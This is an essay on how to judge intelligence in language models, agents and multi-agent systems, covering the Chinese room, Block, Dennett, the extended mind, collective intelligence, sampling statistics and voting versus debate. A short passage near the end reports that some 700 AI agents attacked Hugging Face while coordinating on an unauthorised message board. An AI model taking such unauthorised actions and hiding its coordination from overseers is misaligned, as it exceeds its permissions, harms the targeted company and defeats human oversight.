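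Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man has become two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, so by the same reasoning, stomachs would understand things too.

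Searle's answer depends on the assumption that if something inside a man understood Chinese, the man would understand it too, which is far from obvious. Someone could memorise a chess program written in an unfamiliar code, work through it in his head and beat a strong player without learning that the game was chess. The ability to win would exist in him, but it would not be his in the ordinary sense. Searle could answer that winning is only performance, but the example still shows that we cannot assume a person shares every ability of a process he carries out.

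Defenders of the systems reply must also assume that the right program is enough for understanding, whatever runs it. Searle is right that good answers alone do not establish this. So the reply shows a gap in his proof, but it does not prove that any system understands.

Present-day models also make Searle's case harder to imagine. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 70 billion multiplications for every token, so a man who did one multiplication a second would need more than 2,000 years to produce a single token. Searle can fairly say that speed doesn't matter in principle, but his argument depends on our confidence about what the man would and would not understand, and we have little experience to base that confidence on.

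Searle's objection applies whatever equipment is added to a model, whether a robot body or a timetable search. He imagines himself inside a robot with a camera and moving arms. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks such equipment matters more. We cannot ask a simple chatbot to walk over and check whether a pot is full of water, but as engineers add vision, and then a body that can act, he thinks we need less caution about using the word "belief".

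Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain a machine. He thought other materials might also produce understanding if they had the same causal powers as the brain. But he did not specify those powers, so an engineer cannot use his theory to test a new system. He would agree with the woman that the chatbot understands nothing, but the right train would not have changed his mind.

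### Block's nation and his table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block had already described a stranger system in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a person cry out and pull away, regardless of what the person is made of. Block imagined that the government of China persuades its billion or so citizens to imitate a human mind for an hour. Each citizen does the job of one tiny part and communicates by radio with the others and with an artificial body. If functionalism is true and the citizens do their jobs correctly, the nation as a whole can be in pain, which Block found very hard to believe.

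His example bears mainly on consciousness. The nation might answer the question about Turin well, though slowly, and Block would still doubt that it felt anything. Functionalists can reply that it is also strange that a brain feels pain, since no single neuron does. Block needs the sense that a conscious nation is absurd to count as evidence against a theory, while functionalists have to explain it away as a failure of imagination.

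Even a functionalist who accepts that Block's nation is conscious has little reason to say the same of an ordinary multi-agent system, because five chatbots that discuss a timetable and then vote don't copy the organisation of a mind part by part, as the nation's citizens do.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its lines. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would always make sense, but Block thought the machine had no intelligence and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers who chose them.

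Nobody could build such a machine. Even if only ten words made sense at each point in a 100-word conversation, the table would need 10^100 entries, and astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. But Block was attacking the idea that sensible replies are *by definition* enough for intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample can refute a definition.

His point is useful in less extreme cases too. A correct answer is better evidence of ability if the system worked it out than if somebody stored it in advance. A language model is far too small to contain Block's table, but it can memorise some questions and answers from its training text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a continuing dispute over whether models perform well because they have human-like capacities or because they match shallow patterns. In practice,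 new questions help show whether a system is relying on stored answers, because a table contains only what someone put in it. They would also help test the woman's chatbot, which might have been returning saved answers about popular journeys.

### Dennett's less and less clever parts

Dennett was more optimistic about how a whole can be cleverer than its parts. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he defended a common habit in psychology and AI of explaining an ability by imagining a little person inside who has it. Like Minsky, he thought a little person as clever as the whole would explain nothing. But he thought a team of little people, each with a narrower job and less intelligence than the whole, would be progress. The theorist then explains each of them by a team of still duller ones, and continues until the jobs are so simple, such as answering yes or no, that a machine can obviously do them.

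This gives the systems reply an account it otherwise lacks of how the whole could understand when the parts do not. Dennett thought that once a theorist has explained every ability this way, understanding has no further ingredient to find. Searle would answer that dividing up meaningless work only gives smaller pieces of meaningless work. They can agree about every step of the mechanism and still disagree about whether the whole understands. On either view, however, the method is sound for explaining performance, since a working program shows that simple steps can together perform a difficult task.

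Many AI systems stop at the first step. The "leader" in the society of Zhuge and colleagues, for example, was itself a complete language model. The group may have done well because the leader weighed the answers sensibly, but this does not explain the leader's good sense. Dennett's method would require explaining the leader's network itself, down to operations as simple as multiplying and adding. Until someone has done that, the group's success does not support the theory that intelligence comes from mindless parts.

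It is fine to build a system from capable parts, but we should then ask how much capability each job needs. Engineers can test this by replacing one member with something simpler and seeing whether the results get worse. When Zhuge and colleagues replaced the group's leader with a vote, the group did worse, so at least some of its performance depended on having a capable model in that role. If the vote had worked just as well, more of the credit would have belonged to the arrangement.

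### Where the system ends

Crediting "the whole" also requires knowing what belongs to it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised this problem for people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes everything he needs, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as she did before she recalled it.

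For Clark and Chalmers, a book has to be more than useful to count as part of its reader's mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary.

Edwin Hutchins found something similar on a larger scale when he studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship measured the directions of landmarks and telephoned them to another sailor, who logged them. A plotter then drew the directions as lines on a chart, and the point where they crossed was the ship's position. The team repeated this every few minutes. No one sailor did the whole calculation. Part of it was built into the chart, which was designed so that drawing a straight line could replace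 a good deal of trigonometry.

Hutchins applied this to the Chinese room, which he thought clearly showed that a system's abilities may differ from those of a person in it. This is persuasive if the ability is answering questions or finding a ship's position. It doesn't settle whether the room understands Chinese, and the sailors Hutchins studied understood a good deal about what they were doing, unlike Searle's man.

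Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. They give the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip expands as the room gets warmer, but the room itself doesn't expand. In the same way, Otto's thinking may depend heavily on his notebook and still take place entirely in his head. They also hold that thinking involves states that have meaning of their own, whereas ink on paper means something only because people have agreed on how to read it.

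Clark replied that he never claimed the notebook thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it is still part of a thinking system. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the defenders of Otto's notebook still have to say which connections are close enough to make something part of the system. They propose constant access and automatic trust, which are reasonable conditions but make the boundary a matter of degree.

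These arguments treat three possible additions to the woman's chatbot differently. One is a calculator, which is always available and whose results the model normally accepts, but which contains nothing about the user or the journey. Clark and Chalmers might include it in the thinking system if the model used it constantly, while Adams and Aizawa would call it a tool.

A memory file is much more like Otto's notebook, especially if the agent wrote the notes itself, reads them before every step and acts on them without question. The comparison is weaker if the harness retrieves notes only occasionally or if other people can edit them.

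A human reviewer who approves each booking is the worst candidate, because a reviewer is supposed to check the system's work instead of trusting it automatically. If the reviewer corrects every wrong train, the product will have a perfect record, but that record will mainly reflect the reviewer's ability to check a timetable.

Adams and Aizawa's requirement about meaning could exclude the model itself as well as the additions. If a model's words, like the file's, have meaning only because people read them, both fail the requirement, and redrawing the boundary won't help. Testers can measure performance without settling this. They can include the calculator, the file and the reviewer or leave them out, as long as they publish which they included.

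### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Psychologists have tried to test whether groups of people have an intelligence of their own. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, studied 699 people who worked in groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. The researchers were looking for a group counterpart of *g*, a tendency to do well or badly on all kinds of task.

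They found such a tendency and called it *c*, for collective intelligence. It accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in the groups' scores. In the first of their two studies, of 40 three-person groups, *c* also predicted how well groups later played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of about 0.5. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

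In *The structure of group task performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this and later studies. They concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak, because the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also showed that a misleading factor could appear if a few groups made no effort at anything, since those groups would score badly on every task and the scores would seem to share a common cause.

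Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) answered with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combined data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor that predicted performance on further tasks. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. The team included some of the original researchers, so a large test by independent researchers would be valuable, but the size of the combined sample makes it harder to blame the result on a few lazy groups.

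If *c* is real, it strongly supports crediting a group with an ability that we can't work out from its members' test scores. But this support covers only performance, because the studies didn't have to show that a group understands or feels anything beyond what its members do. A high *c* also doesn't mean that a group beats its best member, because *c* compares groups with other groups.

The results also don't transfer automatically to groups of language models. In people, *c* is related to social sensitivity and to sharing the conversation fairly, but La Malfa and colleagues found that many multi-agent systems have no real negotiation. To look for *c* in AI, researchers would have to give many groups of agents a wide range of tasks and check whether the same groups kept doing well, because one team's high score on one test can't show this.

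### Beliefs in an agent's files

Several philosophers have asked where a language model's mind would be if it had one. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) place an agent's beliefs and desires largely outside the model. They compare the model to the cerebral cortex because it does most of the agent's processing, which credits the model with far more than a comparison to a language area does. But the agent also records observations, goals and plans as English sentences in files, and the harness determines how the model uses them.

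Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent with a written life story. A program adds what the agent observes to a list of memories, and a language model picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and plans the next day. One agent's story included a goal to plan a Valentine's Day party, so it invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory file, and that its desire for a party is the sentence describing that desire.

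Whether this is right depends on what a belief is. On one theory, a system believes something if it is disposed to act as if it were true, given what it wants. On another, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer explains its behaviour well. The Smallville agent qualifies under both theories, because it is hard to explain those conversations without reference to the party. But some philosophers hold that belief also involves a tendency to have certain conscious experiences. By their standard, an agent without consciousness would be a borderline believer at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the link to consciousness and point out that we could probably tell that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

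Their theory applies the idea behind Otto's notebook to a computer file, and Adams and Aizawa would object to it for the same reasons. If an engineer replaced the model with a weaker one and kept the files, the agent would still have the sentence about the party but would probably organise a worse party. So an agent's beliefs could be in its files while its ability to reason depends mostly on the model. Locating the beliefs in the assembled system therefore does not show that its intelligence is there too. A separate paper by Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, asks whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own, and looks for evidence in their internal representations and their dispositions to act.

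### What we talk to

Chalmers, who wrote about Otto's notebook with Clark, returned to the problem of boundaries in a 2025 paper on what people talk to when they use a language model. He says this thing has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes something, and he leaves open whether this amounts to real belief. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his admission that such states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment. That makes the term safe to use, but having quasi-beliefs is therefore no sign of intelligence.

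*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates he considers. One is the model, but it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones. Another is the hardware, but a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. A third is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This works unless the product switches to another model partway through the conversation.

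Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each passes the conversation so far to the next. In the Simons Foundation's summary of his seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the thread as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, argued in 2025 that no such entity lasts through a conversation. He compares a conversation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor may have a full transcript of the earlier visits, but they are still different doctors. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two running copies of one model are exact duplicates. They concede that this answer fails if the product switches between models.

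Beckmann and Butlin have a more technical answer. As a model processes a text, it stores the results of its calculations at each token and uses them at later tokens through a mechanism called attention. In Llama 3 70B, which they use as an example, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate connections to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). So the text is not the only link between one step and the next. They take this as support for the virtual instance, and accept that a conversation that switches models may involve more than one mind. The connections exist, but a large flow of information within a program doesn't by itself show that the program has a mind.

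Keeling and Street draw the boundary more widely than anyone else here. They suggest that the character a user talks to arises from the interaction between the user and the model or models, as each tries to predict the other. In their view, the character exists if describing its beliefs and desires lets us predict the conversation more efficiently than describing the machinery would. They leave open whether the character is conscious.

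They also explain when not to count an additional mind. When two people playing Dungeons & Dragons act out a queen and a bard, an observer could predict much of the game from what the characters want. But the observer can predict it more simply and reliably from the players' minds, so the characters do not count as two further minds. We can apply the same standard to a multi-agent system. If we can already predict what it will do from its members' abilities and instructions, adding a group mind explains nothing more. If we can't, there is at least a reason to study the group as a unit.

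None of these proposals settles what deserves the credit for finding the right train. A thread is a good answer to the question of what the woman was talking to, but it includes the timetable search only as text the search added to the conversation. The assembled system includes the search itself. Someone asking whether a friend is still the same after a software update may reasonably judge a different thing from someone asking whether the product can plan a journey.

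## Choose what to judge, and sample it enough

What someone should judge usually depends on the decision they have to make. The woman with the wrong train wants to know whether to rely on this chatbot for her next journey. A programmer choosing a model for a new travel service needs to judge something else, and so does an official who worries that the same model could help criminals.

The smallest unit to judge is one reply. Next come the model that wrote it, the agent, and the assembled system, which may include several agents and some people. A larger unit can usually do more, but it also has more parts besides the model that might explain its success.

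### Four decisions

Someone comparing two models should judge each model over many replies, because the better model may have an unlucky try. They should not compare whole agents, because benchmark scores also depend on the harness, and a good harness can make the weaker model look stronger.

The boundary of a model is less obvious. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the network's core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives every possible next token a score. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the wording of the question and the method of picking a token from the scores. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. They also think a fair comparison lets each model work in the conditions where it does best, even if the prompts differ, because a wording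 that suits one model may work badly for another. Testers then have to check that no prompt gives away the answer.

A buyer should judge the whole product on the tasks it will do. Testing only the agent could miss an out-of-date timetable or a checker that rejects correct answers. Judging the product together with staff who correct it during the trial would hide its errors. If a clerk will also check every booking in normal use, the buyer should judge the product and clerk together to predict how many customers will get a good ticket, and count the clerk's wages as part of the price.

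A buyer can also be satisfied with something a scientist would dismiss. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries only because he has memorised which vases are which. An auction house that sold only those vases could happily employ him, though he could not judge any others.

The right unit for estimating danger is the most capable system that somebody could plausibly build around the model, rather than the product on sale, because criminals can add tools or find a way around the filters. Even if a product's filter blocks every harmful answer, the model inside could still produce one.

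A single agent in a basic harness is too small for this purpose. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed about 150 failures by an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It estimated that general improvements to training or the harness could plausibly fix around half of them. It then took ten failed attempts and removed one type of failure, in which the model abruptly drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support. Agents succeeded in four of the ten. The experiment was tiny, METR had picked a failure that looked easy to fix, and four out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. But it shows that a finding that a system can't do something may quickly go out of date.

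Judging a unit that includes skilled people can lead to the opposite mistake. If expert chemists use a model to make something dangerous, their own knowledge may explain most of the result, so testers also need to know what the same chemists can do without the model.

The best unit for judging a claim of general intelligence is an assembled system, specified in advance, that handles every kind of task without people changing its parts. A bare agent may fail only because it lacks a tool. A system that includes people is too large, because a person who chooses one program for translation and another for chess supplies much of the generality.

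### How the unit changes a verdict on creativity

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes language models from the agentic systems developers build around them, and distinguishes two senses of creativity. In the functionalist sense, a system is creative if its products are new, surprising and valuable. The ontological sense also includes how the work came about, how its surroundings influenced it, and who made it.

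Franceschelli and Musolesi had argued in earlier work that language models fail the ontological requirements. They think agentic systems do better. An agent can produce a draft, evaluate it and decide whether to return it or try again, which resembles the process that the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in creative people. It can also respond to its environment and to the work of other agents. They therefore judge the agentic system more favorably than the model alone, but they still find no interest in the task for its own sake and no intention behind the work. Experience also does not change the model itself.

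Franceschelli and Musolesi reach the same verdict on the most radical kind of creativity whether they judge the language model alone or the whole agent. This kind of creativity changes what is possible in a field, as the first abstract paintings did. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that an agent that writes its own tools still has the language model's limits, because the same model writes the tools. They concede that nobody has a good test for such creativity, so this part of their verdict is hard to check.

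Even within one system, the verdict on a step can differ from the verdict on the finished work. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of a chef who invents a new way to cut carrots but serves an ordinary stew. Familiar steps can also produce something original. Their distinction between model and system is not entirely sharp, though, because a model that reasons before it answers can generate an idea, reject it and try another within a single reply.

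*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) uses an even larger unit, teams of language models. A win for such a team doesn't tell us whether one of its members would have won alone. Trained human judges rated the ideas without knowing which came from people. Before the judging, the researchers had GPT-4.1, one of the models in the study, rewrite the ideas from both sides to make them more alike. This removed clues about who wrote what, but it also meant the judges weren't rating exactly what either side had written.

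### Why a failure can hide an ability

A tester who has chosen the right unit can still learn very little from one reply. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. People also lose track of long, tangled sentences because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

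Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs to distinguish performance from competence. Psychologists already do this when they study babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But babies stare longer at an object floating unsupported, as if surprised, which suggests that their poor hand control had hidden what they knew.

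A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. That made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to programs that classify images. One network labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Another failure is harder to explain this way. Nine networks could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People found the second task trivial when given the same two answers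 to choose from. We can't learn much about current models from networks this old, but testers can still use the method of ruling out alternative explanations for a failure one at a time.

For the woman's chatbot, a tester could paste the correct timetable into the question, state the date and ask again. If the chatbot still names a weekday train, missing information can't explain the mistake. The tester should also put the same questions to some ticket clerks, because clerks get trains wrong too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

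### When a model counts as capable

People could excuse any failure by appealing to hidden competence unless there is some limit on when they may do so. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, under some set of background conditions, the model must reliably succeed across a range of questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. "Trying" in this sense requires no will or awareness.

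They suggest checking for it by changing the question. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would fail this check, even though 57 is the correct sum. The woman's chatbot should give a different answer if she changes Sunday to a day with a different timetable, but the same answer if she changes "before noon" to "before midday".

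The tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the replies that were not attempts at the task, and counts the successes among the rest. Discarding these replies matters most when developers have trained a model to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. If hardly any replies remain, the tester has little evidence about whether the model has the ability.

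This account has two practical weaknesses. Testers can try only some of the possible prompts and settings, so they can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge that the check doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text changes the task. Still, their account makes reliability part of the definition, which explains why a single try is such weak evidence.

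### How many tries are enough

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails one try with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails all of *k* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.05, a single try will fail 95% of the time. Even 20 tries have a 36% chance of all failing, and it takes 59 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

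A run of failures also gives an upper limit on a model's plausible success rate. Suppose a model fails 20 times out of 20. A model that succeeds on 14% of tries would still do this about once in every 20 such tests, since (1 − 0.14)^20 is about 0.05, so the result does not safely rule out a 14% success rate. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

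One success in 59 tries shows that a model can sometimes produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable. A user with all 59 answers would still have to find the right one. To support a claim of reliability, we can swap success and failure in the formula. If a model gets all 59 answers right, its failure rate is probably below about 5%.

All of this depends on the tries being independent. If the tester asks again in the same conversation, the model reads its earlier answer and may repeat or avoid it. The tester should start a new conversation each time and check that the product isn't returning a saved answer.

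A tester also learns little about other questions by repeating one. If a model has no chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, its average success rate is 5%. But a tester who picks one question at random and asks it 59 times has only about a 50% chance of seeing a success, not the 95% they would have if the success rate were 5% on every question. A good test therefore needs many different questions and several tries at each.

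### When one reply looks brilliant

A brilliant reply deserves as much suspicion as a stupid one, because the model may have memorised it. Harding and Sharadin cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect problems, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

Someone may also have picked the reply from many. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a remarkable reply on each try, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. People who see only that reply, perhaps on social media, cannot tell whether it is typical of the model.

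The user may also have done much of the thinking. Franceschelli and Musolesi report a strong correlation between the creativity of a prompt and that of the output. A user might reject five drafts, explain what is wrong with each and publish only the sixth. The idea that readers admire may then have been the user's. Anyone using a reply as evidence of a model's ability should ask for the whole conversation and the number of attempts, then test the model on new problems of the same kind.

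Sometimes, though, one reply is enough. If a company claims that its chatbot never names a train that doesn't run, the reply the woman got refutes the claim. If the company claims 99.9% accuracy and a buyer's first question gets a wrong answer, the buyer has good reason to doubt the claim, because if it were true, a first answer would be wrong only one time in 1,000.

One failure can also be enough when failures do serious harm. If an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account on its first day, its owner should stop it without waiting for a larger sample. The owner only has to decide whether the agent is safe to leave running, not whether it is intelligent.

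A single success may be enough to matter when an ability is dangerous. One set of working instructions for a weapon could do serious harm even if the model's next 50 attempts were useless. A single success can also show that something is possible. If a system writes a correct proof that nobody had found before, it can't have memorised the proof and is very unlikely to have reached it by luck. We would still need more attempts to know how often it can produce such proofs, and a record of the work to know how much people helped.

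### Abilities spread across many agents

Taking more samples from one model does not help if the danger comes from many agents acting together. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each lack general ability but have it collectively. The paper uses AGI to mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one system.

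They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent takes charge and asks another to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines everything into a summary. In their example, none of the four could have produced the report alone.

They expect such networks largely for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will often prefer cheaper specialists and pass each job to whichever agent does it best. Shared communication standards make this easier by letting agents from different developers find and use each other's skills. General ability could build up slowly as more agents join, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning the work. This could happen without anyone planning it, and people might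 not notice straight away.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that the network may include people, and that this could make the idea trivial, since a group that includes people can already do what people do. They would still count the network as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow jobs or tasks that need a human body.

One proposal for recognising a patchwork AGI is to look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and watch for clusters of agents that keep working together. This would require information about the connections between agents, which testing them separately doesn't provide.

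The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The financial report is not a strong example, because one agent with a search tool and the ability to run code can now do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues also relied partly on the weakness of single agents in 2025, when most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. Single agents have improved since then, which makes it more likely that one of them will become general before a network does. This improvement affects the argument about cost less, because even a very capable agent may be too expensive for routine work.

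Large groups of agents have already done something that a test of one agent would have missed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, describes how the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part, while people had previously believed there were one or two.

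The attack does not show that the group had general intelligence, because breaking into one company is a narrow task that a single agent might have managed. But the coordination existed only between agents.

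## Work out what combining replies can add

How much better a group of agents should do than its individual members depends on how the software combines their replies, and in simple cases we can calculate the gain. The software can get a strong result from weak replies in three main ways: it can collect many answers and take the most common one, check each answer and keep one that passes, or split a long task into steps that are easy to get right.

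### Voting

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that vote between two answers, one of them right. He assumed that every voter votes independently and has the same probability *p* of choosing the right answer. According to his jury theorem, a large enough group is almost certain to be right if *p* is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if *p* is below one half.

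Suppose the woman asks five chatbots whether a particular train runs on Sundays, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, so the probability of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The probability of exactly four is 36.0%, and of all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With eleven such chatbots, the majority would be right 92% of the time. But if each were right only 40% of the time, the majority of five would be right just 31.7% of the time, and she would do better to ask one.

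Nothing in this calculation requires the chatbots to communicate or even to be intelligent. The whole gain comes from independent mistakes that cancel out.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that on half of the questions all five chatbots copy their answer from the same travel website. On those questions the group does no better than one chatbot and is right 70% of the time. On the other half it is still right 83.7% of the time. The average is 76.8%, so copying removes half of the gain. Even a million chatbots could not get past 85%, because they would still be wrong on 30% of the copied questions.

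### Copies that share mistakes

Copies of one model can make the same mistakes without copying one another, because they share the same weights. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about two railways, and is right 90% of the time about the first and 30% of the time about the second. If half the questions concern each railway, it is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote among five copies raises accuracy to 99% on the first railway but lowers it to 16% on the second, so overall accuracy falls to just under 58%. Condorcet's theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement here, because it requires each copy to be more likely right than wrong on each question, not just on average.

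Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, compares such copies to voltmeters from one factory. Averaging their readings removes random noise, but it leaves any calibration error that all of them share. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If *N* voters have correlated errors, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

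Here *ρ* is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right on the same question. It is 0 if the copies are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two independent voters.

Ferreira measured the correlation by asking small models the same arithmetic questions many times. For a model with 1.5 billion weights it was 0.58, so an unlimited number of copies would count as about 1.7 independent voters. A model with 3 billion weights was more accurate, but it gave nearly the same answer every time, including when it was wrong. Its correlation was 0.92, so unlimited copies would count as about 1.1 voters. Both models are tiny by present standards, so the figures may not apply to larger ones, but anybody can repeat the measurement on a model they plan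 to use.

Making the model pick its tokens more randomly reduces the correlation, which fell from about 0.82 to 0.37 in Ferreira's experiment with the smaller model. But it also makes each copy less accurate. At the most random setting, single copies were right 47% of the time and the vote was right 63% of the time, a result that Condorcet's theorem seems to rule out.

The explanation is that Condorcet considered only two possible answers. An arithmetic problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the wrong votes often split. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time and no two of them ever make the same mistake, the right answer wins whenever at least two of them find it. This happens 66% of the time, compared with 31.7% when there is only one wrong answer.

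Any supposed society of mind should therefore be compared with a vote. Ferreira treats voting as a null model, a prediction of what would happen if the members did not influence each other. A group that beats one of its members may have gained nothing from being organised, but if it beats a vote among independent copies, communication has probably added something.

In Ferreira's tests, three popular arrangements did no better than a vote that used about as many tokens. Copies either debated, shared a message board, or took turns revising the previous copy's answer. Each arrangement got 50% of 60 arithmetic problems right, while the vote got 52%. With so few problems, the true difference could be several points in either direction, so the result is weak evidence that debate does harm. But the groups showed no clear advantage that needs explaining.

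Ferreira also describes a test that a group of copies cannot pass by voting. The clues to a problem are spread across documents too long for any one copy to hold in memory, so every copy fails alone and voting on their answers does not help. If the group solves the problem, it must be because the copies exchanged information. This is close to an ideal test of the critic's claim that systems can do what single replies cannot.

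The results so far are modest. When Ferreira gave the smaller model more than about three facts at once, it usually failed to pass them all on. The larger model usually managed ten. But even groups of the larger model did not reliably solve the full task, because their messages grew longer each round and the running answer drifted.

### Debate

People expect discussion to do more than a vote, because someone who hears a good argument can change their mind. In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced an influential form of discussion for language models. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the software takes the most common answer. Du and colleagues reported that this kind of debate improved models' arithmetic and factual accuracy.

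Because the copies vote after their discussion, an improvement over a single copy could come from the vote alone. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote by also counting the votes before any discussion. They tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine.

| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
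|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

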